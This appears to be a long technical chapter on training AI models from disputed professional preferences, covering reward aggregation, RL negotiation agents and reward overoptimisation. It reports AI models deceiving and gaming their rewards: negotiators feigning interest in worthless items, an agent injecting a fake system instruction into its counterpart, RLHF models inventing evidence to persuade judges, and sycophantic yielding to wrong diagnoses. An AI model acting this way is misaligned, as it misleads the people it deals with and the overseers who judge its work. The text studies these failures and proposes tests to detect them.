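The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet three conditions. The conditions are that the group prefers A to B if everyone does, that the group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order those two, and that no single person dictates the result. Pooling breaks the second condition, which is why deleting reply C reversed the order of the others. Majority contests follow the vote on each pair, but the solicitors' votes show that they may not produce a ranking. Gibbard and Satterthwaite later proved that any rule except dictatorship for choosing one winner from three or more possible winners can sometimes reward a false vote. Changing the formula therefore won't remove the supplier lawyers' incentive to vote falsely.

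Pooling should at least preserve any preference that all judges share, and it does if each answer's score can be set independently. In practice, a reward model computes all scores from the same parameters, and Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that it can then go wrong even where all judges agree. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) repeat the example in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, and it works equally well with contract clauses. In that version, the reward is a weighted sum of two features, detail and plainness. The larger group of lawyers values both equally, while the smaller group only wants less detail. Three drafts score 2, 1 and 0 for detail and 1, 1 and 0 for plainness, respectively. The best-fitting reward puts all its weight on detail.

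Adding a near-copy of each draft hardly changes the reward model's fit. The copy of the third draft loses a little detail and gains twice as much plainness. Both groups prefer this copy to the original, but the reward model scores it lower.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem persists with more flexible reward functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of fixed width. For a weighted sum, they recover the guarantee if the compared answers differ equally in all directions and by equal amounts, and if some further assumptions hold. Even then, the reward can contradict a majority. These results are a reason to collect pairs that differ in every quality that matters, not mostly in length. A developer should also test the reward model on pairs where all the judges agreed, though such pairs are rare with a large panel.

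Other researchers change the fitting rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a rule by Ge and colleagues that ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win, but never ranks an answer above another that every judge prefers. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses linear programs, a standard optimisation method, to construct rewards that respect both unanimous and majority preferences. Both methods still return a single ranking, which does not show that 45% oppose surgery.

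### Choosing a method

How best to combine judgments depends on why the professionals disagree. Random mistakes do little harm in a large set of labels. When Guan and colleagues randomly replaced half the labels in a set of 50,000 handwritten digits with wrong ones, the error of a network trained on them rose from 1.01% to 2.29%.

When judges disagree about the threshold, the developer can fit the cut-point model from the retinal example and then apply a single agreed cut-point to every case. If the severities are known fairly well, about 40 borderline cases per judge are enough to estimate each judge's cut-point to within 0.4 times the noise in a single look.

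When professionals disagree because they work from different frameworks, as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did, the developer should keep each group's judgments apart until someone with the authority has decided how much weight each group gets. What the finished model should tell a patient is a separate decision.

| Method | Best use | Judges per item | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
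| Pooled scores | Slips | One, with a second on a sample of items | Majority choices; an order unaffected by other answers |
| Majority vote | Slips | Three if each is right 80% of the time; about 270 for a 55:45 split | The size of the majority; sometimes any ranking at all |
| Estimated cut-points | Threshold disagreement | Three or more who share many cases | Nothing, if judges do order cases alike |
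| Vote shares | Reporting how divided a profession is | About 100 for a margin of 10 points | Who disagrees |
| Model of each judge | Differences in strictness or skill | One, if each judge covers about 1,000 items | Influence for unusual judges, if weights are learned |
| Chosen panel | Framework disagreement | Five in Gordon's data, with many people per group | Equal votes |
| Range of scores | Finding hidden disagreement | One, over many similar pairs | The cause of the disagreement |
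| Worst-off group | Framework disagreement | At least two from each group | Majority rule |
| Win-rate game | Circular group opinion | One, over many similar pairs | A single fixed answer; protection for minorities |

These numbers are starting points, since some are values the studies used and others come from simple arithmetic. Experts have rarely tested the methods against one another. According to *Hidden Consensus*, Ali and colleagues showed in 2026 that the way developers handle disagreement can change how the trained model behaves, but this doesn't show which way serves professionals best.

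The way professionals disagree can hint at why they disagree. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians marked whether each choice in 50 clinical cases promotes a given value, violates it or is neutral. Pairs of physicians gave the same mark 59% of the time. Of the disagreements, 83% were between "neutral" and one of the other marks, which could mean that the physicians differed on how strong an effect must be to count. In the other 17%, about 7% of all paired marks, one physician chose "promotes" and the other "violates". Interviews should start with these cases, because different cut-offs are much less likely to explain them.

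Some items can have more judges than others. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), a core group of physicians rated many of the items and others added ratings where they were needed. This settled most labels and kept a record of the disagreement. For the tumour question, a developer could start with three clinicians per pair of replies and, if they disagree about surgery, then ask several surgeons and several oncologists.

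## Training a model to negotiate

A supplier and a customer bargaining over a contract want different things, and they have to reach a deal themselves, with no panel to combine their preferences, or go without one. If each side can put numbers on what it wants, a program can score any deal for either side. But these scores don't determine a single correct deal, and a message that wins good terms from one customer may drive another away.

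### Two issues and three deals

Suppose the two sides are settling the price and the delivery date. The supplier gives 70 of its 100 points to price and 30 to delivery. The customer does the reverse.

| Deal | Supplier | Customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues evenly | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Supplier gets its price, customer gets its delivery date | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Supplier gets its price and half of delivery | 85 | 35 | 120 |

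The even split is wasteful, because both sides gain 20 points if each gives up the issue it cares less about. Negotiators call this trade logrolling. The other two deals are efficient (or Pareto optimal), which means neither side can gain unless the other loses.

The choice between the efficient deals depends on whose interest counts. The supplier's negotiator should want the deal worth 85 points to the supplier and 35 to the customer, while a mediator might prefer 70 for each. But the mediator still needs a norm of fairness. Suppose the supplier could get a contract worth 60 points elsewhere and the customer has no alternative. The 70–70 deal then gains the supplier 10 points and the customer 70, while the 85–35 deal gains them 25 and 35. A mediator would pick the first deal to get the largest total, or the second to keep the gains similar.

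A developer who trains the supplier's model on points has to make the same choice in the reward:

$$R = u_{\text{own}} + \lambda\, u_{\text{other}}$$

$u_{\text{own}}$ and $u_{\text{other}}$ are the supplier's and the customer's points, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the customer's points. With $\lambda$ at 0, the model maximises only the supplier's points, and with $\lambda$ at 1, it maximises the total. The 70–70 deal earns a higher reward than the 85–35 deal once $\lambda$ exceeds 15/35, or 0.43. Below 0.43, the reward is highest when the supplier takes everything, so only the customer's refusal can stop the model from doing that.

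The supplier's best demand therefore depends on how often the customer refuses. If the customer always accepts 70–70 and a refusal leaves both sides with nothing, demanding 85 earns the supplier more on average only if the customer accepts that demand more than 82% of the time. A model that practises against simulated customers learns what those customers accept, which may differ from what real customers accept.

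### Four signals for a negotiator

| Signal | What it teaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Human transcripts to copy | Ordinary bargaining, including when people settle | Whether the deal was any good |
| The model's own points | Holding out and refusing poor deals | Honesty, the other side's result, later deals |
| Joint points | Trades such as price for delivery | Who gets what |
| Preferences about conduct | What the judges value in honesty, fairness and tone | The client's interest, if judges see only the conduct; lies that judges don't notice |

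Joint points give no guidance when there is nothing to trade. If the supplier and the customer both gave 50 points to each issue, every division would total 100, so the reward would be the same for a 90–10 split as for a 50–50 split.

### Books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) compared training a model to imitate human negotiators with training it to maximize its own points. Their models were far weaker than today's. They collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people on Mechanical Turk negotiated how to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). The whole set was worth ten points to each person, but each saw only their own values for the items. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

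The team trained one model to imitate these dialogues. They then trained a copy of it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for its own points in negotiations against a fixed copy of the first model. The team also tried planning with each model. Before every turn, the model wrote ten candidate messages, simulated five continuations of each and sent the message with the highest expected score. Then the models negotiated with people, who believed they were dealing with other people.

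| Model | Deals reached | Model's points, deals only | Model's points, all | Person's points, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 6.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Imitation with planning | 72.1% | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

A model that combined reinforcement learning with planning beat the imitator by 8.3 points to 4.2 and reached a deal 94.4% of the time. People were less patient, and walked away so often that the model's average against them was no better than the imitator's. The two sides' combined score was 8.8, down from 10.5 when people negotiated with the imitator. Lewis and colleagues claim that models trained by reinforcement learning outperform imitators in negotiations with people, but this is true only if failed negotiations are excluded rather than counted as zero.

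The tougher models tended to repeat the same demand in new words, which worked better on the imitator than on people, many of whom preferred getting no points to giving in. The models also learned to feign interest in items. In one dialogue, a model asked for four books that were worth nothing to it, gave them up as a concession and ended with all ten points. Nobody had designed this tactic, but the reward counted only points, so a fake concession earned as much as a real one.

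### Harder bargainers in 2026

Recent studies train much stronger models on the results of their own negotiations. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a model with 30 billion parameters obtained more than twice as much surplus (the gain over having no deal) as frontier models such as GPT-5.4 on held-out tests. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu (2026) trained a seller that faced several buyers. It learned to set high opening prices and to probe for the buyers who would pay most.

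Some of this toughness is an improvement. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a model that had not yet trained on scheduling agreed on a meeting in 92% of games, but got its most preferred slot in only 16% and something of no value in 63%. After training, it turned down poor slots and held out for better ones. Agreeing too readily can also cost money. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that had a $500 budget for an iPhone and agreed to pay $900. A developer can prevent that mistake without anyone's preferences by having a program check the budget before the agent commits.

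These results still depend on how the simulated partner behaves. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) uses contracts with seven to ten issues and private weights, and tests its sellers on buyers they did not meet in training, which guards against a seller that only exploits one model's habits. But both parties are told in their prompts that any deal above their walk-away value beats no deal, and the people in Lewis's experiment often did not act that way, so a seller that does well against these buyers may still lose real customers.

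*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) tests whether a negotiator responds to its partner by keeping one side's preferences fixed and replacing the other side's, in 43 pairs of scenarios. For the supply contract, a developer could make the customer care mostly about price, like the supplier. A model that still offers the delivery date in return for a high price has learned a routine instead of finding out what the customer wants.

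There is less work on joint rewards. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains two personas to discuss a question, using an LLM judge's score as the reward. The share of discussions that ended in agreement rose from about 92% to 97%. The personas deliberate about values and have no points to divide, so the result is weak evidence about contract negotiations. The agreement rate is also a poor measure of joint value, since a supplier and a customer can agree to split everything evenly and still leave 40 points unclaimed.

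### How the other side feels afterwards

*What do people value when they negotiate?* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, 2006) introduced the Subjective Value Inventory, a 16-item questionnaire that measures what negotiators value besides points. To develop it, the researchers asked 103 people (students, members of the public and practitioners) what they valued in their own negotiations. Experts sorted the answers, and four groups emerged: feelings about the terms, about oneself (such as not losing face), about the process and about the relationship.

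To test it, they had 104 business students negotiate in pairs over the transfer of some recycling equipment and then fill in the questionnaire. Near the end of the course, the students rated three earlier opponents as possible teammates for another exercise. The ratings had real consequences because they helped determine the actual teams, and the exercise counted towards the students' grades. Students who had reported higher subjective value gave their opponent from the equipment negotiation a higher rating, while the points they had earned made no detectable difference. This is a correlation among classmates, and both measures came from the same student.

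Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, followed negotiators over two rounds. Those who felt better after the first round did better in the second, individually and jointly, even with first-round economic results held constant. Rewarding a model for each deal separately ignores this effect. Suppose every customer who gets the 70–70 deal returns for a second contract on the same terms, so the supplier earns 140 per customer. The 85–35 deal earns the supplier more on average only if at least 65% of the customers who get it return on the same terms.

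### Warm and ruthless agents

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) measured both points and subjective value in an MIT-led competition. The 278 participants wrote prompts for AI agents, which held 180,098 negotiations over a tenancy, a job contract, the price of a chair and similar matters. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and understanding of the other side) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests).

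Warm agents reached more deals, earned more points and left their counterparts more satisfied. Among completed deals, however, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more. In an earlier version of the paper, with about 120,000 negotiations, going from no warmth to full warmth in the tenancy and job contracts added about 259 points to a base of about 1,200. Among completed deals, it reduced the score by about 61 points. Warm agents earned more overall because they kept the other side from walking away, which Lewis's reward-trained models had failed to do.

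The advantage is an average over very noisy results. In the earlier version, warmth and dominance together explained less than 1% of the variation in points, joint value or satisfaction. People wrote their prompts freely, so the warm ones may have been better in other ways. Each negotiation was a single encounter, and AI agents supplied the satisfaction ratings, which correlated with human ratings at 0.576. Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to stay. The competition compared prompts and did not test subjective value as a training signal, though it gives a reason to try it.

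MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two agents that show how training on counterparts' ratings could go wrong. "Inject+Voss" sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction, asking it to list its offers from opening to final and promising that the answers would stay hidden. The agent did very well at claiming value, but in the earlier version of the paper it ranked in the bottom 4% for counterpart satisfaction. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport above all, and to use everything it learned to get value out of the deal. It did well at both claiming value and satisfying counterparts. Training on counterparts' ratings would therefore have discouraged the fake instruction but rewarded showing interest in the other side partly as a tactic.

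Developers can check honesty separately, because in a training exercise they know each side's private values. "I need the books" is false if the books are worth nothing to the speaker, and an LLM judge with access to the values can flag it. Professional negotiators may disagree about whether feigned interest counts as deceit or ordinary bargaining, so the developer should ask several of them before setting a penalty.

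Counterparts' ratings have another weakness as a reward, because a customer will usually be happier with 70 points than with 35. A model trained on overall satisfaction could learn to give its client's money away. In the study of business students, Curhan and colleagues found that points correlated with feelings about the terms but not with feelings about oneself, the process or the relationship. A developer could therefore reduce this risk by leaving out the questionnaire's items about terms and asking judges to compare only dialogues that ended in the same deal.

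### Preference pairs from dialogues

Preference pairs are harder to build for a negotiation than for a contract clause, because the other side's replies affect how each dialogue turns out. *Playpen* (2025), which trains models on dialogue games, builds pairs in two ways. The first pairs a whole successful dialogue with a failed one from the same starting point, which gave about 10,000 pairs. The second pairs two dialogues that are identical up to one message, which gave about 86,000. In both, the preferred dialogue is the one that succeeded in the game, so the pairs don't include anyone's opinion of how the players behaved.

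Suppose the supplier's third message is insulting and the customer ends the negotiation after the ninth. Training on pairs of whole dialogues makes all the supplier's messages in the failed dialogue less probable, including the polite ones. Training on pairs of single messages can target the insult, but only if someone traces the failure back to it. *SDPO* (2025) argues that DPO is poorly suited to social dialogue because it optimises single turns, and proposes training on longer segments instead.

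*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) also addresses the problem of training against a partner that never changes. At a chosen point in a conversation, a coach model writes several messages, a client model writes several replies to each, and the branches continue until the conversations end or reach a set length. Both models then train by DPO on preference pairs from these branches, and the process repeats with the new versions. A supplier's model could practise this way against a customer model that also improves, but health coaching differs from negotiation because the two sides have no points to divide.

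*EmoDistill* (2026) studies bargaining, and compares an LLM judge's scores for each message with a reward based on the outcome. The judge scores messages individually rather than choosing between pairs. Its rubric gives higher scores for pushing towards the agent's own target and lower scores for giving in, so the scores are mostly another estimate of how well the agent is doing for itself.

### An experiment on preferences and fixed answers

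A search turned up no experiment that trains negotiators on professionals' preferences and compares them with negotiators trained on fixed answers. A developer could adapt the trial suggested for a law firm, which sets SFT on written answers against DPO on comparisons:

1. Take contracts with many issues and private weights, as in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, and stop several hundred practice negotiations where the supplier has to reply.
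2. Have experienced negotiators write or compare replies at these points. Those who compare should not know how the negotiation ended, so that luck doesn't influence the choice.
3. Train the two models as in the law firm's trial, and a third on its own points as a benchmark.
4. Have all three negotiate with people, over a kind of contract that none has seen, and vary what the people want.
5. Record each side's points, counting a failure as whatever that side could get elsewhere. Also record false claims about private values, the other side's answers to the questionnaire, and whether that person chooses the same negotiator for a second paid deal.

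The written replies need to include several good approaches to the same situation, or the fixed-answer model will be at a disadvantage for the same reasons as with the four liability clauses. The experiment also needs a fair number of people, because each model would have to complete about 370 negotiations to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in deal rates as large as the one between Lewis's imitator (76.5%) and his model with reinforcement learning alone (67.3%).

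## How a model learns to please its judges, and how to detect it

Lewis and colleagues trained negotiation models against a fixed partner. The models learned to repeat their demands, which worked on that partner but drove people away. A model trained by RLHF is likewise trained against a fixed reward model, and it learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers scored highly by mistake. If the task had an answer key, the developer would see the wrong answers increase. Without one, the main evidence of quality is the judges' approval, which training can raise without improving the answers.

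### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can push before quality drops. Their simplest method was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Human judgments on this scale cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, the team trained other reward models on those labels, and the judge's own score counted as true quality. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. True quality, measured from the starting level, then followed

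$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The number $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how fast the reward model's errors offset that rise. Quality peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at $d = a/b$. The table uses illustrative values, not measured ones: $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$.

| $d$ | Answers to choose from ($n$) | True quality |
|---|---|---|
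| 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 0 |

Going from 150 answers to 1,400 adds only 0.05, so a developer who stops a little early loses almost nothing. Sampling 200 billion answers is impractical, but reinforcement learning can take a model much further from its start because it doesn't depend on finding rare good answers by chance. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted $d(a - b\log d)$, with different constants from those for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe value of $d$ for one method can't be applied to the other. With both methods, the score from the reward model in use kept rising after true quality had peaked.

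The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results up to 60,000. However, their judge was a single model whose judgments were always consistent. For solicitors who disagree about the £80,000 offer, quality follows different curves. Training may still be improving the advice for those who value certainty when it has already made it worse for those who value money, so a developer should plot quality separately for each group.

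### What later work changed

Gao's team found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and an allowed divergence of $K$ (the same quantity as $d^2$), the largest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Keeping $K$ far below $\log M$ wastes some of the data, and raising it far above $\log M$ risks overoptimisation. For 10,000 comparisons, $\log M$ is about 9, but this is only a rough guide because the formula leaves out constants and the share of comparisons relevant to any one task.

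More data also helps very slowly. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by 15%, and increasing it to 100,000 raises the gain by another 12%. Aouad and colleagues tested this rule on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The rule explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality, even when random noise had flipped a third of the labels. The exact shape is uncertain because $\log M$ fitted about as well as its square root in some tests, but formulas that grow faster fitted much worse. The tests still used a simulated judge, and the team reweighted answers from the starting model instead of training a new one.

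DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also describes how the win rates of DPO-type models change as they drift. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the pattern holds across training methods and model sizes, and it can appear before training has gone through the data once, so limiting training to a single pass doesn't reliably prevent it.

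### Longer answers

A reward model can easily learn to favour length. Suppose lawyers compare liability clauses of 100 to 300 words, and 60% prefer the longer clause when the difference is 100 words, perhaps because it covers more. A reward model can fit these votes with a bonus of 0.41 for every extra 100 words. It will then give a clause with 1,000 extra words a bonus of 4.1, which means predicting that 98% of lawyers would prefer it. None of the lawyers judged a clause that long, but training pushes the language model to write one. In the 2024 study of DPO-type methods, smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

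The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* tended to favor longer drafts, and LLM judges may have a similar bias. *RLearner-LLM* (Bao, Denny and colleagues, 2026) trained models to explain the answers to university questions in biology, medicine and law. GPT-4o-mini compared 100 pairs of explanations and preferred those of a wordy SFT model to those of a more concise DPO model 69 times. By the team's automatic measure, the concise model's explanations supported the correct answer much better. Depending on the subject, 44% to 69% of the wordy model's explanations also contained web addresses, which the team counts as invented.

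This is weaker evidence about law and medicine than it appears. Bao and colleagues don't state which subjects the 100 pairs came from, and they report the concise model's other results only for biology. They also varied more than length. In another comparison, GPT-4o-mini chose its own explanations over those of the team's final 8-billion-parameter model 95 times out of 100. The team again attributes this to length, but GPT-4o-mini's explanations may have been better, or it may have favoured its own style.

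When a model learns to please its judges, its answers visibly get longer from one stage of training to the next, and its advantage disappears when the answers being compared are equally long. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, identifies repetition and exaggerated style as other symptoms.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the belief is wrong. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that annotators preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones a significant share of the time, according to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term preference signals, according to its reports cited in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026).

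Their own contribution is to show how a mild bias among judges becomes a strong one in the trained model. Suppose a patient states a false belief, and the starting model endorses it in 20% of its answers. If 60% of judges prefer an endorsement to a correction, endorsements receive a reward 0.41 higher than corrections. The ideal trained model then endorses the belief 27% of the time with $\beta$ at 1, and 94% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.1.

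Training has less to amplify if the starting model is sure of its facts. The same strong training would raise endorsement from 0.1% to only about 5%. Checking average rewards isn't enough, because Shapira and colleagues prove that a few endorsements with extremely high scores can dominate once training is strong, even if corrections score higher on average. In their experiments, reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration.

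Current models still yield to users who insist on a wrong answer. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) had nine models rank possible diagnoses for 1,391 written cases. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without mentioning any new symptom. The models adopted the wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations on average, and in 32.1% when it was close to the correct one.

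| Model | Adopted a close wrong diagnosis | Changed its diagnosis at all in those cases | Adopted an invented disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% | | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.7% | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | | 79.2% | 50.0% |

(Cells are blank where the paper's main text gives no figure.) MedGemma is a version of Gemma with extra medical training, which seems to have made it steadier.

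GPT-5.6 Luna usually moved to a diagnosis that the patient had not proposed. In the control condition, a patient who voiced mild doubt and named no disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who argued for a specific disease. Models therefore respond to being challenged as well as to the patient's particular belief, so a test that counts only switches to the patient's diagnosis misses many of the changes. The study compares finished models, so it doesn't show how much of this behavior came from preference training. Some first diagnoses were probably wrong, and abandoning those did no harm.

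When a question has several defensible answers, agreeing with the user is sometimes right. Only the client with the £80,000 offer can say how much certainty is worth to her, so the advice should change if she says she can't face two more years of this. But the estimate of her chances should not change just because she says she is sure she would win. A rise from 50% to 70% because she sounds confident is a sign that the model has learned to please its judges.

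### Unwarranted confidence

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that people approve flawed answers if they sound assertive. Suppose one draft tells a client that a clause is "enforceable" and another that it is "probably enforceable". Someone judging the drafts without knowing how certain the law is may pick the first because it is more useful if true. After enough such choices, the reward model penalises "probably" everywhere, even where it is accurate.

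In their own experiment, people judging a model's wrong answers were more often confident that the answers were right after the model's RLHF training than before it. This result measures the judges' confidence and is only indirect evidence about the model's. It fits with Chaudhari and colleagues' remark that RLHF can destroy the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right.

A developer can test for overconfidence by giving the model cases with known answers and asking how likely each of its answers is to be right. If the model gives a probability of 90% on each of 50 cases, about 45 answers should be right. If its probabilities were accurate, it would get 40 or fewer right only about one time in forty. On contested questions, the developer can compare the model's confidence with the panel's split. Clinicians divided 55 to 45 over surgery for the slow-growing tumour, so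 a reply that calls surgery "clearly" best is overconfident whichever option is better.

### Answers that convince without being correct

Wen's team also tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, and gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. People approved more of the models' answers after RLHF, although hardly any more were correct, and they accepted wrong ones more often. The models had learned, for example, to support a wrong answer about a story with selective or invented evidence.

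Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the story task, the reward model never saw the story. The model in training saw only the opening, which didn't contain the answer in about 87% of cases, so it could learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. The newer model learned little when given the shortened stories, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

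They repeated only one of the three experiments and none of the human judging. They also accept that the danger is real and has appeared in deployed systems trained on users' feedback. Wen's team replied that a realistic design includes limited information, because judges often can't check everything.

In professional work, a reward model given two liability clauses without the rest of the contract can reward only what sounds right. The developer can fix that by supplying the contract, but it is harder to fix judges' lack of time. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of under two minutes per comparison, which leaves little time to check a long agreement. If approval rises among hurried judges but not among judges with time and documents, the model has probably learned to persuade judges without doing better work.

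### A test plan

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises checking a finished system with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts and calibration tests. When a task has no single correct answer, developers need to plan most of these checks before collecting any preferences.

1. Hold out whole fields. Set aside, say, all contracts under Scots law or all patients under 16, and keep them out of the reward model's training data too. A random tenth of the same English contracts would test only cases like those in training.
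2. Plant about 200 cases with known answers among the contested ones, such as nodules that later scans settled, or contracts in which a lawyer has hidden a contradiction.
3. Ask about each planted case in several ways: with no opinion from the user, with a right one, with a wrong one and with doubt alone. Add a version in which the user reports a new fact that should change the answer, or a model that never changes its mind will pass.
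4. Save the model at the start and at four or so later stages, and record the reward score, the divergence and the average word count at each.
5. Sample several answers per question at every stage, and form pairs whose lengths differ by less than 10%. Test some unmatched pairs as well, since users will get answers of natural length.
6. Have two sets of judges compare each stage with the one before. One set works as fast as the training judges did. The other has the source documents and half an hour per pair. Nobody in either set supplied training data or knows which answer is newer.

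*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) counts an answer as sycophantic if it is wrong and matches a false claim in the question. That definition also includes mistakes the model would have made without the claim. The version of the question with no opinion in step 3 identifies these mistakes by showing whether the model knew the answer.

With 200 careful comparisons, a developer has about an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60 to 40. The comparisons take 100 hours per stage at half an hour each. An LLM judge is far cheaper, but if it shares the reward model's bias toward long answers, it will score as improvements the same changes the test is meant to catch.

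An invented set of results shows how to read the test.

| Stage | Reward score | Fast judges prefer it to the previous stage | Careful judges prefer it to the previous stage | Planted cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 68% | 66% | 74% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 64% | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 61% | 49% | 73% |
| 4 | 2.6 | 60% | 41% | 66% |

The reward score and the fast judges' choices give no reason to stop training at any stage. The careful judges' choices do give a reason at stage 3, where they preferred the newer answers in only 49% of pairs, and the developer should go back to the stage 2 model. This result doesn't prove that quality has fallen, because with 200 comparisons the true figure could be anywhere from 42% to 56%. But the developer already has the stage 2 model and needs a reason to replace it. A sensible rule is to continue only while careful judges prefer the newer answers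 in at least 114 of 200 pairs, which is more than chance would easily produce. The rule will sometimes stop training too early, but stopping early near the peak loses little quality.

Training should stop if accuracy on the planted cases falls or the model clearly adopts users' wrong opinions more often, even if careful judges prefer the newer answers. A nine-point drop in accuracy on 200 cases is unlikely to be luck. If the careful judges prefer the newer answers only in the unmatched pairs, someone should find out whether the extra text is useful before training continues. And if supplier lawyers prefer the newer clauses while customer lawyers prefer the older ones, the average preference can't show which clauses are better.

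### How far the remedies help

The usual protection is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given divergence, true quality was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty kept the model from drifting to where quality falls but didn't raise the best quality it could reach. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Penalising a single symptom, such as length, may help even less. In the 2024 study of DPO-type methods, a length correction did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse, perhaps because the model found other ways to raise its score.

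New preference data raises the peak itself. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao's reward models did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times had no effect. Aouad's rule implies that returns then diminish quickly. Both results apply to comparisons collected in advance. Judging answers the model writes midway through training should help more, because they contain the tricks it has just learned, but Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive collection to future work.

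A developer can also train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. If only one of five models overrates a strange clause, using the lowest score removes the incentive to write it. Neither method corrects an error that all five share, such as a bonus for length learned from the same lawyers. According to the title of a study by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, such groups of models "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

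Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that keeps a model from agreeing with false beliefs more often than it did at the start. In the example of the patient, this change subtracts 0.41 from the reward for endorsing the belief, and the rate of agreement stays at 20%. The correction doesn't remove sycophancy that the starting model already had. Someone also has to identify which beliefs are false, which is easy for an invented disease but impossible for the solicitors' dispute about what good advice should aim for.

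Separate fact checks add information that the judges' votes lack. Bao and colleagues built DPO pairs from a score that gave equal weight to a quality rating and an automatic estimate of whether the explanation implies the correct answer. The automatic estimate improved in 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject. In law it rose for two models and fell for the third, from 0.32 to 0.23. The same checker scored both the training pairs and the test, so the models may partly have learned to score well on it, a risk the team acknowledges. When that check was the only reward, models tended to produce short snippets that repeated the answer.

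The checker also needs a correct answer to compare against. Drafting a liability clause has no single correct answer, so a developer can check only individual facts, such as citations.

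## Deciding whether preferences may stand in for contested professional judgement

Preference data directly show only that certain professionals, given a certain amount of time to compare two answers, chose one more often. The claim that this answer is right, or at least permissible, needs other evidence, even when no program or later outcome can confirm it.

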